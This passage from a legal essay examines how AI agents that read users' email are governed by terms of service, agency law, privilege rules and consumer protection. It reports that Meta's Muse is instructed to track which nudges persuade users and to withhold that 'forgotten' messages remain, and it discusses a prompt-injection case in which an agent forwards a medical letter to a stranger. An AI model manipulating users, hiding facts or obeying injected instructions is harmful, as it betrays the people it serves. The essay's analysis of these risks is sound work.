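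X sends most users outside Europe to court in Texas instead, with arbitration as a fallback. According to ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a retired federal judge in Tarrant County would hear any arbitration, and users have only one year to bring federal claims. Irish law governs X's contracts with users in the EU and the UK, but X acknowledges that this can't remove protections that are mandatory where the user lives. OpenAI has separate terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so the user in London isn't bound by the American ones.

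### What do the providers say about using the mail?

The answer depends on the company, and sometimes on how the user connects the mailbox.

| Product | What the company tells users | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT connected to Gmail | OpenAI doesn't train its generalized models directly on the mail | Exceptions for feedback, pasted text and ChatGPT's own answers |
| Gemini app with Connected Apps | Google reduces personal information, or uses techniques that protect privacy, before training | Users shouldn't connect apps that hold confidential data they don't want used for training |
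| Gemini inside Gmail | Google doesn't train generative AI models on the content | Separate terms cover people in an experimental programme |
| Muse | Meta doesn't share the data with its advertising system or with other users' AI agents | Meta uses de-identified lessons to improve the product |

OpenAI's exceptions are broader than they look. According to its help page, the promise not to train on Gmail data doesn't cover conversations that users submit as feedback (for example, by clicking a thumbs-up), text they paste in themselves, or anything "included in ChatGPT's response". If a user asks for a summary of a letter from an oncologist, the diagnosis in that summary seems to fall within the exception because it is part of the response.

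Whether OpenAI may then train on app data depends on a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which probably matters more to someone with private mail than the rest of the help page. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) explains that consumer products train on conversations by default and users have to opt out. If the user has turned the setting off, OpenAI promises not to use app data to improve its models, even when the data appears in a conversation.

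The user would have much less protection without the help page. The OpenAI contract lets the company use "Content" to develop and improve its services, subject to the same opt-out. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated May 18, counts data from connected services as content. It also lets OpenAI personalise advertisements for people on the Free and Go plans, and the advertising clause has no exception for connected mail. Dots aren't available on those plans, so people who use Dots shouldn't see these advertisements.

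The privacy policy also lets OpenAI disclose personal data more freely than a human assistant could. The company may share data with authorities, "industry peers" and other third parties if it decides, in its "sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms, its policies or the law. A human assistant may sometimes report an employer's crime, but has no right to share the employer's letters if the employer breaks a rule the assistant set. If another company buys OpenAI, the data can go to the buyer.

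When a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI aims to remove it within 30 days. It may keep the data longer for security or legal reasons, and it doesn't have to remove data that it has already separated from the user's identity.

Google's treatment of mail depends on which of its products reads it. According to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, the version of Gemini built into Gmail doesn't use the user's content to train Gemini or other generative models, and doesn't store prompts or answers without permission. The separate Gemini app can draw on a user's mail through a feature called Connected Apps. In that case, according to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, Google trains on interactions after taking steps to reduce the personal information in them. One such step is differential privacy, which adds statistical noise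 so that nobody can work out what a particular person contributed.

Those steps are useful, but Google doesn't seem to consider them enough for sensitive mail. It tells users not to connect apps that contain confidential information they wouldn't want used for training. Most mailboxes contain such information, and people probably wouldn't hire a human assistant who gave them the same warning.

### How does Muse handle what it learns?

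Meta says that later in 2026 it will offer encryption for Muse that not even the company can undo. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes what Muse does with the data in the meantime, based on instructions in files that users can open through Muse's file browser. Every hour, Muse updates notes on its user and on the people in the user's messages, including people who have never used Muse. It records how they met, what they disagree about, and the "tensions and alliances" in a group of friends. It also tries to infer goals that users haven't mentioned and tracks which prompts work on them, as in this example from the instructions: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

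Much of this would be normal for a human assistant. A good one knows which relatives aren't on speaking terms and when not to bring up the accounts. The difference is that Meta also benefits from what Muse learns. Muse's instructions are to remove names and other identifying details, then share lessons that help Meta improve the product, including when nudges are most persuasive. Meta confirmed to TIME that it de-identifies such lessons and uses them for the product as a whole.

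Even a human assistant bound by §8.05 could take general experience to the next job, and "people ignore reminders before breakfast" sounds more like experience than a secret. So Meta would have a reasonable defence if the lessons were that general. The defence would be weaker if a lesson came from one person's illness or divorce and kept enough detail for a friend to recognise that person, even with the name removed.

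Muse's instructions on forgetting are harder to defend. Meta told TIME that users can always tell Muse to forget something. Doing so doesn't necessarily erase the original message from the chat, and the instructions tell Muse not to point that out. A human assistant whose employer asked them to destroy a letter would have to mention any copy that remained. The omission is less serious because the user can scroll up and find the message, but someone who has just asked Muse to forget a diagnosis has little reason to look.

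Walsh (2026) goes further in *Meta's Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, alleging that Meta trains on Muse interactions by default, used human contractors without disclosing it, and hurried the launch despite internal warnings. Walsh is a harsh critic of the product. TIME's findings are firmer evidence because a Meta spokesperson did not dispute them.

### What about the phone, and other people's messages?

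Phone data also includes contacts, location and whatever is on the screen. If a user chooses to connect their contacts, OpenAI uploads the address book, checks which contacts use its services, and tells the user if others join later. With permission, it can also collect the user's precise location. If Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting is on, Google may use screenshots and uploaded files to improve its services, with the help of human reviewers. A screenshot of a messaging app would normally include the other person's messages.

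Those other people haven't agreed to anything, and the OpenAI terms make users responsible for that. Users guarantee that they have all the rights and permissions needed for whatever they put into the service. If connected mail counts as input, few users can truthfully guarantee this, since other people wrote most of what is in an inbox. Users also agree not to use output about a person for decisions that could have a legal or material effect on that person, including decisions about jobs or housing. A landlord who asked a dot to sort through tenants' applications could easily break that rule.

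Another rule forbids users from presenting the software's output as human work. If a dot replied "Yep, I'm here!" from its user's account, as Muse did from Matt Robb's, the user might be in breach without ever having seen the message.

Mail can also end up under another company's terms. When a user connects an app to ChatGPT, OpenAI treats this as permission to send the app relevant content, and disclaims responsibility for the data once the app receives it, unless OpenAI owns the app. ConductAtlas notes that if an AI agent copies something from the mailbox into a post on X, X gets a licence to use the post, including to train AI models.

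### The contracts users don't sign

The strictest limits on what a provider can do with Gmail data come from a contract between the provider and Google. Outside developers who want access to Gmail through Google's programming interface must accept Google's API Services User Data Policy. They may use the mail only for features that users can see in the app. They may not sell it, use it for advertising, or use it to train general-purpose AI models. Their staff may not read it except in narrow cases, such as during a security investigation or when the user has agreed to show them particular messages. The policy probably explains why OpenAI makes special promises about Google data and refers to "Google-specific data-use limitations".

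These rules are close to the duty of confidentiality in §8.05, since they bar the developer from using the email for its own ends. But the developer's obligation is to Google. Google can cut off a company that breaks the rules, which protects users in future but doesn't compensate anyone whose emails the company has already misused. A user who sued to enforce the policy would first have to persuade a court that Google and the developer meant it to give users rights.

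Google also has its own interests, because it competes with these developers. It forbids them to train general models on Gmail data, but warns users on its Gemini app's help page that connected data may contribute to training. Google might reply that it removes personal information first, but a user who chose Gemini because Google already has their email could still end up with a weaker promise than someone who connected ChatGPT.

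The policy governs only data obtained through Google's programming interface. It probably doesn't apply to an AI agent that opens Gmail in a browser with the user's password or reads it from the phone's screen, because neither method uses that interface. Agents that use the access methods with the fewest technical limits may therefore also face the fewest contractual limits.

Dots sign in to other companies' sites for their users, but many websites try to keep such software out altogether. OpenAI itself forbids users to share their login details, make their account available to anyone else, or extract data from its services automatically. If a rival's AI agent logged in to ChatGPT and copied the user's old conversations, the user would probably be breaking all three rules.

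In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser with an AI agent that could shop from inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that Comet identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser when it should have identified itself as an AI agent. Perplexity argued that software working for a customer should have the same permissions as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that it needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then put the order on hold while Perplexity appealed.

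Perplexity's argument resembles agency law but gets little support from it. An employer can authorise an assistant to shop for them, but that doesn't oblige a shop to let the assistant in. But shops rarely have a good reason to turn away a human assistant, whereas Amazon may benefit from excluding outside AI agents, because it sells advertising to people who browse its site and offers its own AI shopping agent. If platforms can exclude outside agents, users may be left with the shop's own, the arrangement most likely to create a conflict of interest.

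The user can also lose out in a dispute between two companies, for example if a shop closes the user's account because an AI agent used it. In section 14, OpenAI warns that third parties' terms may apply to purchases by dots and that the user is responsible for the transactions.

### Can the user keep the mail secret from outsiders?

US law offers two main protections to a user who wants to keep mail from a prosecutor or from the other side in a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the client can lose it by sharing them with an outsider. The work-product doctrine covers material that a party or its representatives prepare for a lawsuit.

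Legal agents don't always count as outsiders when courts decide whether privilege applies. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the federal appeals court in New York held that privilege can extend to an accountant who acts as the lawyer's agent and whose help the lawyer needs to give legal advice. Later courts applied similar reasoning to an independent consultant and a property-management company because they worked for the client much as employees would. According to Greenwood, more than 30 state bar ethics opinions have applied the idea to cloud and software providers.

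That rule didn't cover the defendant in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), who used the consumer version of Claude to prepare material for his defence in a criminal case. The federal court in Manhattan held in February that neither privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the material, because Claude isn't a lawyer and his lawyer hadn't told him to use it. The court also relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, including government authorities. A user who accepts such a policy can't easily claim to have expected confidentiality.

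Two other rulings from early 2026 reached the opposite conclusion. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected material that a woman representing herself had prepared with AI. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a court in Colorado also preserved work-product protection, but restricted how the parties could use AI with confidential material from the case.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. *Warner* and *Morgan* concerned work-product protection, which is harder to lose than privilege because a party generally loses it only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. People who represent themselves have no lawyer to direct their use of AI, so it would be odd to deny them protection for lacking that direction. Greenwood reads *Heppner* narrowly, as a case about a represented defendant who used a consumer product without his lawyer's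 involvement, and the court left open whether the result would differ if his lawyer had directed him to use it.

None of these cases settles whether a lawyer's letters stay privileged when an AI agent reads them in a user's mailbox. The letters were privileged when they arrived, and people don't lose privilege simply by keeping mail with Google. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in their email even though a provider stores it and could look at it. But that case was about government searches, and an AI agent also reads the letters, writes about them and may remember them. An opponent could argue that the user shared the letters with a company that reserves the right to use and disclose them, much as in *Heppner*. Until courts decide this, a user in the middle of a lawsuit would be wise not to give the agent access to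 the lawyer's mail.

A human secretary normally poses no such problem, because the secretary handles the letters as the client's or the lawyer's agent. A provider that refuses to be its customers' agent therefore makes it harder for them to keep their secrets in court or to sue it.

Business customers get better confidentiality terms than consumers. OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default. Anthropic processes data from its business product only on the customer's instructions, and its enterprise customers can inspect logs and set their own retention periods. For health records, providers offer further agreements under US medical privacy law, but Anthropic's doesn't cover its Free, Pro, Max or Team plans. These terms help to show that the customer expected confidentiality, but they don't make the provider the customer's agent, and OpenAI and xAI deny being agents. A court that applied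 *Kovel* strictly could hold that denial against the customer, even though the customer had paid for more privacy.

By contrast, companies that sell software to law firms commonly agree, according to Greenwood, to act as the firm's confidential agent within a limited role. They follow authorised instructions, use the firm's data only to provide the service, don't train on it for other purposes, and let the firm audit and delete it. They agree to this because law firms might otherwise endanger their clients' privilege by using the product. Greenwood doesn't show how many vendors have such contracts or how courts have treated them, but the fact that they exist undercuts the argument that no software company could afford to be its customer's agent. He thinks providers could sell the same commitments to consumers as a premium service.

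## Can a click waive duties of loyalty and confidentiality?

In the United States a click can waive both duties, but a click on standard terms usually won't. For the terms to protect a provider, the click must form a contract, and the contract must either prevent a fiduciary relationship or excuse what would otherwise be a breach. A provider can form a contract with a well-designed screen, but excusing disloyalty is harder because it depends on what the user actually knew.

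### Did the click make a contract?

With clickwrap, the user ticks a box or presses "I agree", and US courts usually enforce the terms. Browsewrap is the other extreme, where a company posts a link to its terms and treats anyone who uses the site as having accepted them. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), a law firm's review of recent cases, also describes a type between the two, often called sign-in wrap, in which a notice near a button such as "Place order" states that pressing it means accepting the linked terms.

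Under California law, sign-in wrap forms a contract if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and the user then did something that unambiguously showed assent. In the Ninth Circuit's *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), two customers had bought home-security equipment on a page where the notice was in small grey text, some way from a "Place order" button with letters about twice the size. A warning that SimpliSafe would save their card details was larger and in navy italics, so the company could evidently have made the notice more prominent. The court held that the purchase hadn't created a contract to arbitrate.

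Two later forms also failed, partly because the notice referred to "submitting" a phone number while the button read "Next". But one of the customers had also seen another form, and both sides accepted that it had created an arbitration agreement. The court sent all his claims to arbitration and left the arbitrator to decide any dispute about which claims belonged there. The decision is unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent, but it relies on published decisions such as the Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025).

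The Eleventh Circuit reached a similar result under Florida law in *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026). A subscriber accused a video service of sharing his viewing history with a social media company. The link to the terms was in small grey text below two large red buttons, and the court held that the terms didn't bind him. One of the three judges dissented because the link was underlined and directly below the buttons. Judges can disagree about whether a normal person would notice the same link, so a company that relies on one is taking a risk.

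A user who never made a contract with the provider isn't bound by the arbitration clause or the limit on liability in the provider's terms. They can still claim that the provider was their legal agent, since agency doesn't require a contract, but they can't sue for breach of the promises in those terms.

This is unlikely to help many users for long, because a provider can fix the problem by showing users one clear consent screen. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, which Proskauer also discusses, a financial app's 2019 sign-up screen didn't bind its users. But two of them pressed "I agree" on updated terms in 2025, after the lawsuit had begun. A federal court in Pennsylvania held that the new terms covered the old dispute and paused their claims so that they could go to arbitration.

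Sometimes the AI agent is the one that clicks to accept the terms. Cahill's *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), written about cryptocurrency services, warns that companies can no longer assume a human knew of the terms and accepted them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets programs make contracts, so a dot that signs its user up to a booking site may well bind the user to that site's terms. It would be much stranger if a dot could accept new terms from OpenAI, because OpenAI's own software would then be giving OpenAI permission to do more with the user's mail.

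### Can the terms rule out a fiduciary relationship?

Some providers, including OpenAI in its business terms, call themselves independent contractors. Under §1.02 of the Restatement, such a label is "not controlling", and DeMott thinks most US courts would treat it only as evidence (*Defining agency and its scope*, 2015).

An independent contractor can also be a legal agent. An outside lawyer, for example, is the client's agent but not the client's employee. According to the notes to a California jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 3705. Existence of “Agency” Relationship Disputed*, whether a contractor is an agent depends mainly on control, and a court can infer agency from conduct. The user would have to prove the agency relationship, though.

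Whether an agency relationship exists is a question of fact, which can help a user get to trial. In *Henderson v. Charles E. Smith Management*, a 1989 case about who controlled repairs to a boiler, a Washington, D.C., appeals court held that the trial judge should not have decided the agency issue without a trial.

Minnesota law gives a written denial of agency more weight. In a 2012 case that DeMott discusses, United Healthcare had hired a company to manage its contract workers, and the two had agreed in writing that neither was the other's agent. When the company became insolvent, a firm that had supplied workers sued United Healthcare for the unpaid bills. A federal appeals court treated the written denial as evidence that United Healthcare hadn't consented to an agency relationship. But United Healthcare also had no control over the company, so the result might have been the same without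 the denial.

Providers can also avoid fiduciary duties if the facts show that they weren't the user's agent. Priceline let travellers bid for a hotel room, booked one for less than the bid and kept the difference without telling them. A legal agent who did this would be taking a secret profit. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that Priceline wasn't the travellers' agent, because the travellers had no control after bidding and the booking was nearly instantaneous. A provider could make the same argument about an AI agent that buys a ticket in two seconds. The argument applies less well to an AI agent that answers someone's mail for a week and takes new instructions every day.

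### Can they narrow the job instead?

Providers have a better chance if they accept that they are legal agents but define the job to exclude the disputed conduct. DeMott gives an example from auctions, where the auction house is the seller's legal agent. A collector who hated a particular coin expert claimed to have told Sotheby's to keep that expert away from his sale. Sotheby's consulted the expert anyway and didn't tell the collector. A New York court held that it had no duty to tell him, because he had agreed to give it "complete discretion" over consulting experts.

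In another case, an auction house secretly promised a bidder that he could return a painting attributed to Théodore Rousseau if an expert later rejected the attribution. After he bought it, an expert did so, and the owners got the painting back, now much harder to sell. A federal appeals court held that the auction house hadn't been disloyal, because the owners had given it sole discretion to cancel a sale that exposed it to liability.

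These cases appeal to providers because the sellers never got a full explanation. According to DeMott, an agreement about the scope of the job can be valid even if one side kept quiet about relevant facts and the wording was vague. A provider could therefore write that its service is only to carry out the user's tasks, and that it acts for itself when it analyses data to improve its products.

The timing of the click also helps the provider. A legal agent owes few or no fiduciary duties before the relationship begins, and users generally accept the main terms before they hand over their mail. The provider could argue that it was free to bargain like any other business when the user accepted. That argument wouldn't cover later changes to the terms, because by then the provider has the mailbox and, if it is a legal agent, owes the user candour.

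Narrowing the job probably works for some purposes, such as declining to give tax advice, but it is doubtful that it lets a provider mine a user's inbox. The auction houses used discretion that their sellers had given them over the sale itself, whereas a provider that mines an inbox uses secrets it holds only because it does the user's work. Section 8.05 protects those secrets even after the job ends, so using them for something outside the job shouldn't remove that protection. Otherwise, a human assistant could sell an employer's letters after hours. A court could still disagree, since the auction sellers also complained of disloyalty and lost.

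### What counts as consent?

If mining the inbox does fall within the relationship, the provider needs the user's consent under §8.06. The older Restatement introduced most of the duties of loyalty with "unless otherwise agreed", which made them easier to waive through standard terms. The 2006 version sets conditions for valid consent, which Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* also lists. The legal agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every fact that it knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect.

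These conditions don't apply to the duty of care, so terms that require users to check the software's work may well defeat a claim over a letter sent to the wrong doctor.

Suppose a user clicks "I agree" to terms that let the provider use connected email "to improve services". Those words state a purpose without saying what the provider will do with the email. They could cover anything from counting how often the software fails to open an attachment to paying contractors to read letters from an oncologist. Many people would accept the first and refuse the second. If the provider knew that contractors would read the mail and didn't say so, it also failed to disclose a material fact. The click should therefore not excuse the provider for letting them read it.

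A Delaware decision that DeMott cites supports this by analogy. Shareholders had approved a plan that let directors award themselves shares without meaningful limit. The court held in 2012 that, despite this approval, the directors had to show that the awards were fair.

Courts sometimes infer consent from a well-known business practice, so a provider might argue that users implicitly consent because everybody knows that technology companies learn from data. A photographer who specialised in babies lost her case against her picture agency for taking on other baby photographers, because such agencies need a range of pictures to offer. But she knew how the agency operated, whereas few users know what a provider does with their mail on its own servers. Consent to one kind of disloyalty also doesn't extend to another. DeMott borrows an example from tort law, in which a person who agrees to a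 fist fight hasn't agreed to have a finger bitten off.

The provider also cannot argue that the user would have agreed if asked. The law requires actual consent, partly because legal agents would otherwise be tempted to act first and hope things turned out well.

A better screen could get valid consent under Section 8.06, which doesn't require the user to choose wisely. When the user connects the inbox, the provider could explain that it will train its models on the text of the emails, that staff may read some of them, and that it may not be able to remove them from a trained model. "No" would be as easy to press as "Yes", and the AI agent would work either way.

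OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is closer to this than a blanket clause is, but it is on by default. DeMott compares consent to disloyalty with consent to an intentional injury, where the legal test is whether the person was actually willing. Under that test, a user's failure to find the setting is weak evidence of willingness.

### When are terms too unfair to enforce?

A limit on liability reduces what the user can recover but, unlike consent, does not excuse the breach. A user could win the argument about consent and still have to go to arbitration and recover no more than $240.

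An American court can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, which roughly means extremely unfair. Courts generally consider both how the company got the user's agreement and how one-sided the term is. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports a suggestion that terms putting all responsibility on the user could be vulnerable to this challenge. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* predicts closer scrutiny if a developer programs its software to put the developer's interests first, for example by buying from a preferred shop.

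Neither points to a court that has struck down an AI agent's terms on this ground, and users can't count on a court doing so. In the *SimpliSafe* case, the trial judge rejected the customers' argument that the arbitration clause was unconscionable, and the customers didn't raise that argument on appeal.

European consumers have more protection. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. In *Aziz* (2013), the EU's highest court told national judges to ask whether a company dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations. Few people would knowingly agree to let strangers read their medical letters to help a company improve its products.

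Courts don't review the price or main subject of a contract for fairness if the wording is plain, so the provider of a free AI agent might argue that the user's data is the price. That argument would be difficult to make if the contract used a phrase as vague as "to improve services", because the wording would not be plain.

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains much the same test. It also prevents a company from excluding liability for failing to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, or from limiting that liability to less than the price paid. A British user may therefore keep a protection against carelessness that an American user can sign away. But it isn't clear whether a court would treat an AI agent as a service or as digital content, which has its own rules. These laws also don't create a duty of loyalty, so a user who gets a waiver struck out must still show that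 the provider owed a duty and broke it.

### Can the user undo an AI agent's mistake?

American users have one narrow right that standard terms can't remove. Section 10(b) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, also numbered 10(2), lets an individual undo the result of an error made while dealing with someone else's program if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them. The Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 10, §9410. Effect of Change or Error* includes the model law's ban on varying this right by agreement.

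For example, someone who types "100" instead of "1" into a shop's automated order form could use this right to cancel the order if it went through at once, but not if the shop had shown a confirmation screen first.

Lawyers disagree about what happens when a user asks for one item and their AI agent orders 100. Using the example of self-heating mugs, Stern and Greenwood (2025) argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that, regardless of the provider's terms, the user can reverse the purchase unless the provider offered a way to catch the mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the Act in much the same way.

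They are right that companies can't contract out of section 10(b), but its wording doesn't support the rest of their argument. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*, like the model law, requires an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another ...". The mug buyer made no error, and the AI agent was the buyer's own. The drafters' official comment confirms that the rule covers only human errors and leaves a program's errors mainly to the law of mistake.

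That law might still help. Stern and Greenwood explain that a person can sometimes escape a contract if they were mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake hurt them materially, and they did not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A shop that receives an order for 100 self-heating mugs for a one-bedroom flat might have reason to know. But it could reply that people who let software shop for them take the risk of its mistakes. Stern and Greenwood leave open whether they do.

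PocketLaw's *Electronic error* reproduces a differently worded rule from Maryland. It covers errors in a message that a consumer created "using an information processing system", and doesn't require the system to be someone else's. A user could argue that an AI agent is such a system. But the rule seems to belong to a statute about software and other digital information, so it may not cover mugs.

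Section 10(b) could also apply between the user and the provider. Suppose a user mistypes a message and a dot immediately buys a more expensive OpenAI subscription. The user made the error, and the dot is arguably OpenAI's program when OpenAI is the seller.

According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), card issuers in Britain commonly suspend or reverse a disputed credit-card charge, while people who paid by bank transfer must try to recover money that has already left their accounts.

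Even on the broadest reading, section 10(b) only undoes transactions, so it can't bring back a letter that the AI agent has sent to a stranger. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) points out that the statutes on electronic payments don't settle disputes between user and provider over whether an AI agent exceeded its authority. Courts have to decide these disputes case by case under the common law, using evidence such as the user's statements and any existing records.

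### The providers' case for limits

Providers have good reasons to want some limits on their duties. A human personal assistant has one employer and a salary, while Muse has a free tier and has to work for anyone who signs up. Greenwood wants providers to accept duties of loyalty, but he regards their terms as standard risk management. He thinks their worry that the full set of agency duties would be commercially unworkable is legitimate. A company that can't predict what a mistake will cost may also raise its prices.

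*Agents Aren't Agents* also warns that undivided loyalty to users could produce "AI henchmen" that carry out illegal or harmful orders. But loyalty doesn't oblige a human assistant to break the law, and providers can exclude other harmful tasks when they define the agent's job. They can do this without claiming any right to use the user's mail for their own purposes.

Some users might prefer to exchange their data for a service. A student whose inbox is mostly advertisements, for example, could reasonably trade access to it for a free AI agent. This is a good reason to let people waive confidentiality, as §8.06 already does, but it doesn't justify putting the waiver in a clause that few people read. A provider can hardly claim that users have agreed to what it does with their mail if it expects most of them to refuse once it explains this to them.

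## Who owes what to the user when an AI agent mishandles private data today?

A user whose AI agent has leaked, exploited or deleted their mail can bring a claim under contract, negligence, privacy or consumer protection law without proving that the company owed them a fiduciary duty. In the United States, these laws help users more when a company has used the mail for its own ends than when the software has only made a mistake. Users in the UK or Ireland have clearer rights, but any compensation would probably be small.

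In California, companies that built, altered or used an AI system can't escape a claim by blaming the software, under a state law in force since January, AB 316, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The user must still show that the company did something wrong and that harm followed.

### What counts as harm?

American federal courts hear a claim only if the plaintiff has suffered concrete harm, a requirement called standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The agency had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Supreme Court let those people claim damages for the false entries. The Court ruled that the other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the agency had seen their entries.

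A user whose clinic letter has reached a stranger can probably sue in federal court, but a user who only suspects that a provider is mining their inbox may not be able to. In *Thele v. Google*, two Gmail users alleged that Google had switched on Gemini's "Smart features" for every Gmail, Chat and Meet account around October 10, 2025, after previously leaving users to opt in (National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?*, 2025). A federal judge in San Jose dismissed the case in July 2026. Vivian Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends such cases, explains that the plaintiffs listed sensitive things Gemini "could have" read but didn't identify anything it had read. They couldn't get an injunction either, because they could remove the risk by turning the feature off. The judge allowed them to amend the complaint, according to MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge*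 (2026).

About five weeks later, another judge in the same court reached a different result in a case against Otter, whose software joins online meetings and takes notes. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she found a plausible injury in the recording, transcription and retention of private conversations without consent. The rulings are consistent, because the people suing Otter could say what the software had done with their conversations. Users usually can't say what a provider has done with a mined inbox, since the mining happens on the provider's servers. They therefore have a harder time suing when a company hides its misuse well.

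This obstacle exists only in federal court. State courts set their own standing rules, and arbitrators don't have to apply the federal one. An arbitration clause can therefore remove this problem for a user, but it creates several others.

The economic loss rule can also block negligence claims when the loss is purely financial, and many states don't compensate distress on its own. The exception for agency relationships helps only users who can prove that the provider was their legal agent.

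Pennsylvania law may give users another basis for a claim. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole the personal data of about 62,000 hospital staff and used some of it to file false tax returns. The state's supreme court held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care to protect it. This duty existed apart from any contract, so the staff could claim their financial losses. A user could make a similar argument against a provider that holds their mail, but other states are less willing to allow such claims, and even in Pennsylvania the argument wouldn't make embarrassment count as a financial loss.

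### The outsider's trick

Here, the AI agent follows a hidden instruction in an email and forwards a letter from the user's clinic. The stranger who wrote the instruction is the most obvious wrongdoer, but the user will probably never find them.

The natural claim against the provider is negligence. The user would argue that a careful company doesn't let its software send a medical letter to an unknown address without asking. Prompt injection is a well-known attack, and Meta and OpenAI already make their AI agents ask before taking some actions, so they could hardly call such a check impractical. The provider would reply, correctly, that nobody can yet stop every attack, but a company that knows some attacks will succeed has more reason to limit the harm they can do. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, warns that care that seems reasonable today may look negligent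 once the industry's standards harden.

A user could win that argument and still recover nothing. If someone used the letter to run up medical bills in the user's name, the user could claim the financial loss, though the economic loss rule might bar the claim. If the letter only revealed a diagnosis to a stranger, many American courts would find no loss that negligence law compensates.

Contract law adds little, because the American terms put most of the risk on the user. OpenAI says that sharing health information may call for extra review, which is a weak commitment.

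California's consumer privacy statute offers users a more promising claim. It lets residents claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving a loss, if a company's poor security exposes certain kinds of unprotected data, including medical information linked to a name. The company can't remove this right in its terms of service. The main dispute would be whether the company's security was unreasonable or the attack was good enough to beat reasonable security. People mostly use the statute after hackers break in, and it is somewhat unclear whether it also covers a letter that the company's own software sent.

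American courts apply breach of confidence mainly to doctors, banks and a few other relationships. English law is broader and can bind anyone who receives information knowing that it is confidential. But in *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court held that a customer couldn't use breach of confidence, or the related claim for misuse of private information, against a shop that had failed to keep hackers out. Both claims require the defendant to have done something with the information. A user could try to distinguish *Warren* by arguing that the provider's own software sent the letter. A provider would say that the attacker sent it, using the software as a tool. The user seems to have the stronger argument, but no English court has decided the question for an AI agent.

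If a different company trained the model, the user could also sue that company for negligence or for supplying a defective product. PYMNTS notes that Florida's attorney general has used the defective-product theory against OpenAI. That theory suits physical injuries much better than leaked letters, because American product liability mostly covers harm to people and property. The developer would also point out that it didn't choose which mailbox to connect or which actions needed approval.

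The mail host, in this case Google, owes the user the least. Its servers received a valid token and a request within the token's scope. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts what mail hosts can disclose, but it lets them hand over a message if the sender or the recipient consents, and the user consented when connecting the account. Google's records may still be useful because they can show exactly what the AI agent sent and when.

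### The mined inbox

When a provider uses a user's mail to choose advertisements or train a model, the user's best argument is often that the provider said it wouldn't. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A false statement on a help page can be deceptive even if it isn't part of the contract.

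The FTC has already dealt with a similar case involving Unrollme, a service that read people's inboxes to help them unsubscribe from newsletters. The FTC alleged that Unrollme told users it wouldn't touch their personal emails, while its parent company took receipts from their inboxes and used them in market research that it sold. Under a 2019 settlement, Unrollme had to stop misrepresenting its practices, tell the affected users and delete the receipts it had stored, unless users agreed to let it keep them. It didn't pay a fine, whereas a human assistant who did the same would have had to hand over the profit.

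The FTC would have a harder case if the provider had said nothing false, because it would have to show unfairness. That requires a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims for its "AI lawyer", rather than conflicts of interest between companies and their users. They are somewhat encouraged by the agency's unfairness cases against phone apps that collected and disclosed too much data. The FTC's endorsement guidelines, which require advertisers to disclose payments that could affect a recommendation's credibility, might also apply to an AI agent that steers its user to a sponsor. Nobody knows yet whether the FTC will use these powers against AI agents. Individuals can't sue under Section 5 themselves.

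Most states have consumer protection statutes that allow private lawsuits. California's requires the plaintiff to have lost money or property, which may be hard to show if the AI agent was free. A paying subscriber could argue that the service was worth less than they paid because the provider was using their mail. State privacy laws also limit what companies can do with sensitive data, but in most states only the attorney general can enforce them.

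In *Khan v. Figma*, a pending lawsuit, the plaintiffs allege that Figma, a design software company, changed its terms after customers had handed over their data, then opted them into AI training by default (Holland & Knight, 2026). A provider that did the same with connected mailboxes would face similar claims and the problem of showing that its users had agreed.

### Is the provider an eavesdropper?

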